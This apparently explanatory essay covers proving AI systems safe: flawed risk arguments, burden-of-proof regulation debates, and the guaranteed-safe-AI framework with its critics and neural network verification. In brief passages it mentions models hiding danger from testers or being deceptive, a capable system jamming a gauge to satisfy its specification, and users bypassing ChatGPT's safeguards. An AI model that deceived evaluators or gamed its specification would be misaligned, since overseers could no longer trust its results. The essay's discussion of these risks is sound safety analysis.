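Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for such errors. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the calculation and everything it relies on are right. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for "the argument is sound". Then

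P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose that an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 100 if it is flawed. The chance of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which is nearly all of the total risk and ten thousand times the argument's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

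A guess of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a flaw can be compared with the record of errors in science and medicine. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of doses wrong, even though they know that a mistake can kill. In 1954 the physicists who designed the Castle Bravo bomb at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

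The best test case is the particle collider, which some people feared could create matter that would swallow the Earth. A safety analysis for the collider at Brookhaven put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. Part of the wider case for safety was that the Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of similar collisions from cosmic rays. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone alive to make this argument must be on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. They corrected the argument and arrived at an even lower risk, but by then the collider had been running for five years on a flawed safety report.

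*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano went much further for the larger collider at CERN, speaking at a conference of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster. People make mistakes far more often than that, so the figure is what the physics implies if nobody has made one.

Ord and colleagues calculate how strong the CERN safety argument needed to be. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people at stake, the risk of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. The collider has since run without disaster, but that would also have been by far the most likely result if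 the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the argument says, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Some critics say the method would forbid everything, because nobody can fully rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way in which a pencil could do this, so *not* dropping it looks just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. Applying the method to their own reasoning, they say that even if it has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, a reader who would otherwise revise one in a billion to one in a million should still revise it to about one in 10 million.

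Arguments for the safety of an AI system have less to build on than these, because no well-tested theory predicts what such systems will do. If an argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, and the system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster if the argument is flawed, the risk is at least 1 per cent, whatever figure the argument gives. A mathematical proof can eliminate the risk that exists when the argument is sound, but the risk from a flawed argument remains, as the rowhammer attack on a "provably" unalterable memory cell shows.

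As with tests, a second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. In the example where the total risk is 1 in 100,000, if a second, independent argument is equally reliable and also puts the risk at one in a billion, the probability that both are flawed is only one in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 90 million. The CERN physicists did something like this. They argued that black holes would evaporate, then that stable ones would be unable to lose their electric charge, and then that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

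### Putting the burden on developers

Somebody has to produce these arguments. The blogger Akash argued in 2023, in *Shifting the burden of proof*, that it should be the developers. Some people who worked on testing AI models seemed to him to assume that a model was safe unless an outside team of testers found something wrong with it. He wanted developers to provide evidence that their models are safe, and a government body, or one that the government approves, to review it. (How such reviews work in law is a separate matter.)

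His first reason is that the stakes are lopsided. The worst outcome is the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, so *L* in the threshold is enormous, while *B* is only the value of getting safe AI a few years or decades sooner. His second is that testers may be unable to find the danger, especially if a model has learned to hide it. Developers also have more money, expertise and access to their models than any outside team, so they are in a better position to do the work.

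Readers of the post replied that this amounts to a ban. Nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so a law that literally required one would stop all AI development. If officials applied the law loosely, they might accept thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies can afford to write, or proof of some narrow property that has little to do with the danger, such as never producing a racial slur.

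Defenders of the proposal answer that a duty to show safety beyond reasonable doubt is different from a prohibition. Some prefer the term "burden of evidence", because "proof" suggests something conclusive. Regulators could also accept more than test results, such as an argument that a developer's training method would not have produced a deceptive model.

The critics are right that the rule currently amounts to a ban on releasing the most powerful models. Akash himself says that nobody has concrete answers about what evidence would be enough, and that until companies develop tests that can prove safety, "we should err on the side of caution". Stopping a release is the right result if the probability of disaster is above the threshold, but it does a lot of damage if the probability is far below. For a model that could at worst cause moderate harm, *L* is small and ordinary testing may be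 enough to clear the threshold, so the rule bans every model only if it holds them all to the same standard.

"Beyond reasonable doubt" is also a poor standard for this purpose. If a regulator takes it to mean 95 per cent confidence, a 5 per cent risk remains, which is 500 times the threshold in the example above. A regulator who takes it to mean certainty can never approve anything.

Another worry is that a strict rule would hold back a careful developer while a careless one goes ahead. If there is a risk *q* that somebody else will cause the disaster even when the careful company holds back, then its own release adds a risk of only *p* − *q*, and that is the figure that has to stay below *B*/*L*. If *q* is larger than *p*, the release lowers the risk of disaster. But every developer can say this about its rivals, and probably believes it, so the argument supports applying the rule to all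 of them at least as well as it supports exempting one.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Akash's model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to research and document a drug's risks before selling it. But drug regulators are sometimes too slow and sometimes too lenient. When the FDA delays a good drug, people die whom the drug would have saved. Critics say this has happened many times, and they point out that the FDA approved a Covid vaccine later than Britain did. The agency has also drawn criticism for approving an Alzheimer's drug too readily.

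Some people who share Akash's aim would rather copy aviation, where too much caution mostly costs money. That makes aviation an easier model to defend in public but a worse comparison for AI, because if AI could cure diseases, delaying it would lead to deaths, just as delaying a drug does.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants the law to put the burden on developers. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* he proposes that AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, should be illegal without safety bounds that are provable, or "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compares this to the rule against selling a drug without figures for its side effects. Provable bounds and quantitative bounds are very different standards. By "provable" Tegmark means that the laws of physics rule the harm out. The drug comparison supports only the weaker demand for a number, because no drug company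 has shown that a side effect is physically impossible.

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira, Tegmark debates Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark says that a law would list harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Each company would have to persuade independent experts that its system is sufficiently unlikely to cause these harms. He says the builder of a nuclear reactor must similarly calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and may choose any design that meets the limit.

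Ball replies that nobody can prove a negative. He says the aviation authority asks a manufacturer for positive statements about parts, such as that an engine's turbine blades have a certain chemistry and meet a certain standard, rather than for proof that its plane won't crash. He doubts that anyone can write such statements for a system that does almost everything. He also expects that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to protect themselves, perhaps by having it demand that a model cause no job losses.

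Tegmark agrees with Ball about the aircraft parts but says the government wants to know the overall figure, such as the number of flight hours between failures. This is a fair description of the aim, but the figure is hard to get because nobody can count cases of a disaster that can happen only once. It would have to be calculated, as it is for the reactor, and the calculation may be flawed. The reactor's limit would also be lax for AGI. At exactly that rate, 400 reactors would have a meltdown about once every 25 years, and the world could recover from each of them.

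Ball would mostly let people gain experience with the technology, deal with harms through lawsuits, and gradually turn the lessons into standards, as societies did with cars. He admits that lawsuits don't work for the largest disasters, because even OpenAI could not pay for a pandemic, and nobody would be left to compensate if everyone died. But he thinks governments can often guard against such disasters at other points, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen for pathogens. Tegmark accepts learning from mistakes for most technology, including most AI, but not where a single mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs, which the public may not buy.

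Part of this disagreement is about probability. Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, which rebroadcast the debate, notes that Ball gave 0.01 per cent as his probability of doom and later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot, because he doesn't consider the concept serious. The host, Nathan Labenz, says that no argument could get him below 1 per cent. If the benefit is 1 and the loss is 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, which is exactly Ball's figure, and Labenz's is at least a hundred times higher. Even so, Labenz doesn't love the idea of an FDA for AI, because he thinks patients should have the right to try medicines that might save them.

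### Consensus in place of proof

Ball and Tegmark had met to argue about the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon among the early signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* puts the total at over 50,000.

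The statement calls for a consensus and doesn't use the word "proof". A consensus can rest on any mixture of evidence, so nobody has to say in advance what would be enough, and the text is short enough for people with little else in common to sign. Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause extinction, rather than a ban "in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

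But the statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how many of them must agree. Scientists might keep disagreeing about a safe system, or agree that an unsafe one is safe, much as the experts behind the Brookhaven report agreed on a flawed argument. Ball also argues that to learn whether superintelligence is safe, researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. If only one approved group may do so, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which is dangerous in itself.

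The condition about the public is easier to measure but easier to exaggerate. In the institute's poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark says that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 per cent, which would include people with no opinion.

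### Precaution applies to delay as well

Proposals like these are versions of the precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers have argued over for decades. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) separates weak versions from strong ones. He accepts the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A strong version prohibits any activity that might do substantial harm unless the activity's supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

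Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks. If a new drug might harm patients, the principle forbids selling it, but it also forbids withholding it, since that might harm them too. Sunstein says people fail to notice this because they focus on the risk in front of them and neglect the others, and because they feel losses more keenly than gains they never had. He still thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention". He would match the response to the evidence, with more research when the evidence is weak, disclosure when it is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still.

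In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, another law professor, Noah Sachs, replies that the strong principle neither demands zero risk nor ignores trade-offs. By shifting the burden of proof to firms, it makes them study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. This answers Sunstein only if regulators also weigh the harms of delay when they review a firm's evidence, rather than having to refuse approval whenever any doubt remains.

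*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to estimate what people lose by delaying superintelligence. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day. It assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching it then increases their life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if *p* is below 97 per cent. In the terms used above, the benefit is 1,360 years and the loss is 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

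The threshold has gone from 0.01 per cent to 97 per cent because of what *B* and *L* include. Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. If we also count future lives equally, and assume that humanity would otherwise go on at its present size for another 100,000 years, the loss for each person now living grows from 1,400 years to about 101,400. The benefit stays at 1,360 years, so the threshold falls to 1.3 per cent. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that it leaves out other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and so among the people whose lives Bostrom wants to extend, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

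The threshold also depends on who is deciding. Bostrom observes that old or ill people have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young, healthy people do. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors should accept a higher one, even though they value their own survival. If so, developers' willingness to risk their own lives doesn't show that the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

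The 97 per cent figure does not mean that Bostrom would launch at that risk if waiting could lower it. When he assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the danger starts very high and falls slowly. He favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects researchers to learn most once they can study the real system. In one of his models, they test the system repeatedly during the pause, and its chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Such tests can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but a very dangerous system keeps failing. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom says this helps only if those in charge are willing to act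 on a failure.

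## What a proof of safety would have to contain

A developer that has to keep the risk of disaster below 1 in 10,000 needs a way to calculate that risk, and tests alone rarely establish a figure that low. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to calculate a bound on the risk. Its 17 authors include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark.

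Their framework combines a specification and a verifier with a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which a system acts and of how its actions change them. The specification says which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets it. If all three exist, the developer can offer a guarantee of this form:

P_W(the system breaks *S*) ≤ *p*

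The proof would show that, if the world behaves as world model *W* describes, the probability that the system breaks specification *S* is at most *p*. In the strictest kind of proof, *p* is 0. Otherwise, a regulator can compare *p* with the highest risk society accepts, which the authors think people should ideally set through collective deliberation.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a controller fills a water tank that is 10 metres deep. Once a minute it reads a gauge. If the gauge shows 9 metres or more, the controller orders the inlet valve to close, and otherwise it orders the valve to open. The specification *S* is that the water never rises above 10 metres. The world model *W* consists of four assumptions:

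- With the valve open, the water rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute.
- The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres.
- The valve closes within a minute of the order.
- The water doesn't rise while the valve is closed.

If the gauge shows less than 9 metres, the true level is below 9.1, and a minute later it is below 9.3. If the gauge then shows 9 or more, the controller orders the valve to close. The valve takes up to a minute to close, and the level rises by at most another 0.2 metres in that time, so it stays below 9.5. If the gauge still shows less than 9, the true level is still below 9.1, and the same argument applies to the next minute. A tank that starts with a reading below 9 metres therefore never overflows, however the inflow varies within its limit.

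Real valves sometimes stick, so suppose *W* instead allows the valve to stick open with a probability of at most 1 in a million on any day. The probability of an overflow within a year is then at most 365 in a million, or about 0.04 per cent.

*W* could also be wrong. A burst pipe might flood the tank from above, or a leaf might jam the gauge. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If the chance of something that *W* excludes is 1 in 10,000 each day, the formula gives 0.9999^365, or 96.4 per cent, for a year. The tank's risk of overflowing might therefore be up to about 3.6 per cent a year, roughly a hundred times the risk from a stuck valve. As with the safety arguments that Ord and colleagues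 examined, most of the risk is outside the calculation. The proof contains no information about ε, so engineers can estimate it only from experience with tanks.

### The world model

A world model takes the state of the world and an action as input, and outputs what may happen next. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the output to be a set of probability distributions, in which case the guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set. This lets a modeller account for what nobody knows without guessing at it, just as the tank's model limits the inflow without predicting it.

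Some specifications need no world model. "The controller orders the valve to close whenever the gauge shows 9 metres or more" concerns only a program's inputs and outputs, so a programmer can prove it from the code. "The tank never overflows" describes a physical outcome, so proving it requires assumptions about how water and valves behave.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a machine-learned collection of causal models, which people test by checking whether it assigns enough probability to established scientific models. At level 3, human experts have audited the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the system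 meets its specification in every possible world.

A model can also be right at first and become wrong because the system changes what the model describes. The paper's example is self-driving cars. Once other drivers are used to these cars, they may start to drive more aggressively around them. A safety figure calculated from the drivers' old habits would then no longer apply, even though the proof would still be valid.

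### The specification

The specification takes the system and the world model as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the tank doesn't overflow. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. At level 1, a panel of people judges whether the system is safe, and at level 2, an AI system interprets a rule written in ordinary language. Level 3 is a handwritten formal rule about something limited, like the water level. At level 4, the rule is in formal logic, but neural networks decide which physical situations its terms apply to. Level 5 combines parts that AI systems wrote and people checked, and level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want, in every context.

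A system can meet its specification and still do harm. A controller that never opens the valve meets the requirement that the water always stay below 10 metres, but if the tank supplies a hospital, patients may die. The engineer would have to add a second requirement that the tank never runs dry.

Specifications can also fail because they refer to something that is easier to measure than what people care about. Suppose the engineer writes "the gauge never shows more than 10 metres". This does no damage with a simple controller, but a more capable system that looks for every way to meet the requirement could jam the gauge and let the tank overflow. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning.

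### The verifier

The verifier takes the system and the world model and produces a bound on the probability of failure, ideally with a certificate that anybody can check. Verifiers are graded on eleven levels, from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to programs that look inside the system for inputs that might make it fail. At levels 6 and 7, testing would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 is a sound bound, which is never lower than the true probability according to the world model, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. The authors say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

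Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, note that a 300-line program can check any proof written in Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. An untrusted AI system could therefore write the proof, as long as people wrote the checker.

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different system from the one that runs. For example, verifiers sometimes treat a computer's numbers as exact. Adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 should give 1, but a computer using the most common format for decimal numbers gets 0, because the format has no room to store the extra 1. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that conclusions about neural networks which ignore rounding are "completely irrelevant". A proof that ignores rounding isn't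 a proof about the real program, but "completely irrelevant" is too strong for a network with a wide safety margin.

### Trying to write "does not harm people"

For a chatbot, the corresponding guarantee might be:

P_W(the chatbot causes somebody to be harmed within a year) ≤ 1 in a million

A proof of safety would first need a definition of harm. If a chatbot harms everyone it leaves worse off than they would have been without it, then it harms a job applicant who loses out to a rival who used it to write a better letter. If only physical injury counts, a chatbot that talks a pensioner out of her savings does not harm her. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to formalise in general and that people will disagree about borderline cases.

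The definition of causation matters just as much. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The answer protects most readers but shows a few how to make a poisonous gas. Whether it harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next, so *W* has to include people.

The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest leaving human behaviour open, like the inflow to the tank. But the tank's model works only because it assumes a limit on the inflow. If the inflow could be anything, no controller could prevent an overflow. Similarly, if readers might do anything after reading an answer, every answer could lead to harm, and the only bound that holds is *p* = 1. To get a lower figure, the modeller has to rule out some human reactions, and nobody knows which ones are safe to rule out.

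Someone could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. To check this, the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which Dalrymple and colleagues call difficult. A ban on certain words would be easy to verify, but the chatbot could give the same dangerous advice in other words.

Narrower specifications are more promising. The specification for a self-driving car can be a ranked list of driving rules, and the one for a system that designs medicines can be a limit on how toxic its molecules may be. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because ordinary language is so open that specifying safety "seems intractable". That is a big concession, since most people use frontier models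 as chatbots.

David Manheim, who has researched resilience, argues more generally in his 2023 post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that a system can be called safe only if there is a test it could fail. A metal rod, for example, might be rated to carry a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range. Engineers can test the rod against these limits, and it passes or fails for a particular use. If a company sells a language model without stating what the model must not do or where people must not use it, there are no limits to test it against, and Manheim considers such a model unsafe.

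Commenters objected that the rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. People can also discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, though nobody has written a standard for bears. Manheim accepted the difference between whether a thing is safe and whether anyone knows it, and narrowed his claim to say that if nobody can say what it would mean for a system to be unsafe in a certain way, nobody can claim that it is safe in that way. This seems right. A certificate is a statement about a particular *S* and a particular *W*, so a system without stated limits of use can't have one. But the system may still be harmless, and test results are still evidence about it, even if the testers can't fully define "dangerous".

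### Objections that apply to every proof

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, argues that proofs will only ever be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground intact or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

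This is true of every proof about a physical object, including the proof about the tank, and Ammann agrees that her guarantees are about a model. Hatfield-Dodds has a related complaint about the whole framework: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers list the dangers that worry them and ask directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

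But a proof can be useful if it replaces a question with easier ones. The proof about the tank replaces "will it overflow?" with questions such as "can the water rise by more than 0.2 metres a minute?", which an engineer can answer by measuring the pipe. A proof about whether an AI system will harm people replaces that question with ones about how people react to what they read, which are no easier to answer.

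Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

Dickson also objects that, even if a proof about a device is correct, the buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her is the one it describes. The manufacturer may have made a mistake, or somebody may have added a backdoor. Ammann would link the certificate to the machine cryptographically and use hardware that reveals tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro want such hardware to erase its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. These measures would make fraud harder, but the buyer would still have to trust the factory that made the hardware, or have someone inspect it.

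### Objections to proofs about the open world

Other objections have little force against a proof about a tank but a great deal against one about society. Dickson says that a modeller would need detailed and complete data about the initial state of the relevant parts of the world. Ammann answers that only exact predictions require this. A model can correctly put the temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Similarly, the engineer needs to know only that the water level starts below 9.1 metres, not where each molecule is. This answers Dickson wherever a rough limit is enough and somebody knows a limit that holds.

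Such limits are hard to find even for simple objects. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to simulate. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat some human players. But nobody had proved how far the springs could differ from real rubber. An error in the robot's model might lose it a point, but an error in the model of a laboratory that handles viruses could do much more harm.

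The most detailed argument is about machines that make DNA to order. According to Ammann, Dickson claims that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

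Ammann replies that a much cruder check would be enough to show that a virus can't infect people. For each protein the virus codes for and each protein on the surface of human cells, scientists would model whether the pair could let the virus into the cell. This would require simulating only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable in a safety test. She admits that her wider plan, which also includes a store of antibodies and a monitoring system, is too hard for current capabilities. Her specification is also narrower than "harmless", since a sequence that produces nothing that can infect human cells could still code for a poison or a virus that destroys crops.

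Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2024 paper, gives a different answer in a comment on the dispute. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That is a much more realistic goal, because it leaves the biology to the board and the proof only has to cover a machine that compares sequences with a list. But Hatfield-Dodds had read the earlier proposal fairly accurately. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and the 2024 paper describes a system that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit.

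Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough if a simple backup is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still make the system safe after the next step or two. This would work for the tank, where the backup closes the valve. It wouldn't work if an AI system had already released a virus or published a dangerous recipe, because no backup could undo that.

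Dalrymple and colleagues offer a cleverer reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans. If such systems can exist, they argue, then accurate enough world models must be possible too. But a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs to find only one. And even if an AI system did contain an accurate world model, people might be unable to read it.

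The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that it will get better at finding proofs but says the hardest work is in modelling and specification. Most of the published progress is in proving. Ammann reports that AI systems went from solving 26 per cent of the problems in a standard test of formal mathematics to 63 per cent in a year. She expects AI assistants to help with modelling as well, for instance by finding cases that a draft specification misses. She wants people to be able to audit the finished models, so that a mistaken or deceptive assistant can't introduce errors unnoticed.

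A commenter on Ammann's post, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that it matters. He also calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this second complaint unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several projects had funding, including some from the British agency ARIA, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme. The first complaint is stronger. A verified power grid would be valuable, and might stop an AI system from causing a blackout, but it would not be evidence that the AI system is safe in other respects.

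In the same reply, the critic goes too far by claiming that a real guarantee would make it pointless to plan to monitor a system while it runs. An alarm that sounds when the tank fills faster than 0.2 metres a minute checks an assumption that the proof has to make.

### Whether anything less than proof would be enough

Hatfield-Dodds's first objection is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree. They propose verifying a model's actions rather than the model itself. The model would submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and a simple program would check the proof before the action was taken.

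Tegmark and Omohundro go further and expect that the powerful systems in use will mostly not be neural networks. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good method, AI could rewrite it as ordinary code that comes with a proof and runs just as well. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified code but doubts that it will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. There are examples on both sides. People have turned their sense of how objects fall into equations, but nobody has written down how they recognise a friend's face.

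Omohundro claims that an AI system that accepts only formally specified problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem humans want solved. That would be true only if people could specify all of those problems formally. Nobody can formally specify "write a kind letter to my aunt", so companies will keep selling systems that attempt such tasks without a proof. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

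Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only option. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is secure, there must be some way to break into it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find it. Omohundro concludes that the general approach is "not optional".

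The theorem is about whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found it. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a device could be secure even if nobody ever proved it. Omohundro blurs this distinction when he says that a complex system without a formal proof is very likely to be unsafe. The theorem also applies only to what the axioms describe, so it can show that a proof of a computer's security exists, but it can't supply axioms about people.

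The practical advice is more convincing than the theorem. If an attacker is much better than any human at finding flaws, a password system with a proof is safer than one that has only survived every attack so far. Tegmark and Omohundro say that people with other approaches should explain "how they guarantee success", but they don't yet have a guarantee against the worst outcome either. They put off specifying "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with easier problems, such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials.

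## How properties of a neural network are proved

A requirement for a neural network, as for any other program, needs no world model if it mentions only inputs and outputs. Such a requirement is usually that, for every input in a set *X*, the network's output lies in a set *Y*. A verifier tries to prove this or to find a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*.

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, which need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: carry on ("clear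 of conflict"), or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between two simulated ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, aimed to rule this out with proofs. For one property, *X* was a range of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, and *Y* was every set of scores in which "clear of conflict" isn't the lowest. They proved this property for all 42 networks they checked, in about eight hours of computing.

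The researchers also found failures. In one situation with a large vertical distance between the aircraft, a network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. They concluded that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The specification was wrong, and nobody had noticed until the verifier produced the counterexamples.

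Proving these properties doesn't prove that two aircraft won't collide. That would also require a model of how aircraft move when they follow the advice. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition that ran four verification tools on 12 problems involving networks that steer physical systems.

The other common kind of property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance δ of it, where "within δ" usually means that no single number in the input changes by more than δ. For a photo, this means that slight changes to the colours cannot change the network's answer. Researchers care about local robustness because many networks lack it, and it is often possible to find a change too small for a person to see that makes a network mistake one object for another.

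Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five inputs. At the first, they proved robustness within a distance of δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. At another, the network was robust even for δ = 0.1, but proving this took about four hours, compared with 6 seconds for δ = 0.01. They also tried to prove robustness around every input at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, but succeeded only for small networks.

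### Why each neuron can double the work

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), where *z* is the neuron's total. A ReLU is active if its total is positive and passes that total on unchanged, and it is inactive if the total is negative and outputs 0.

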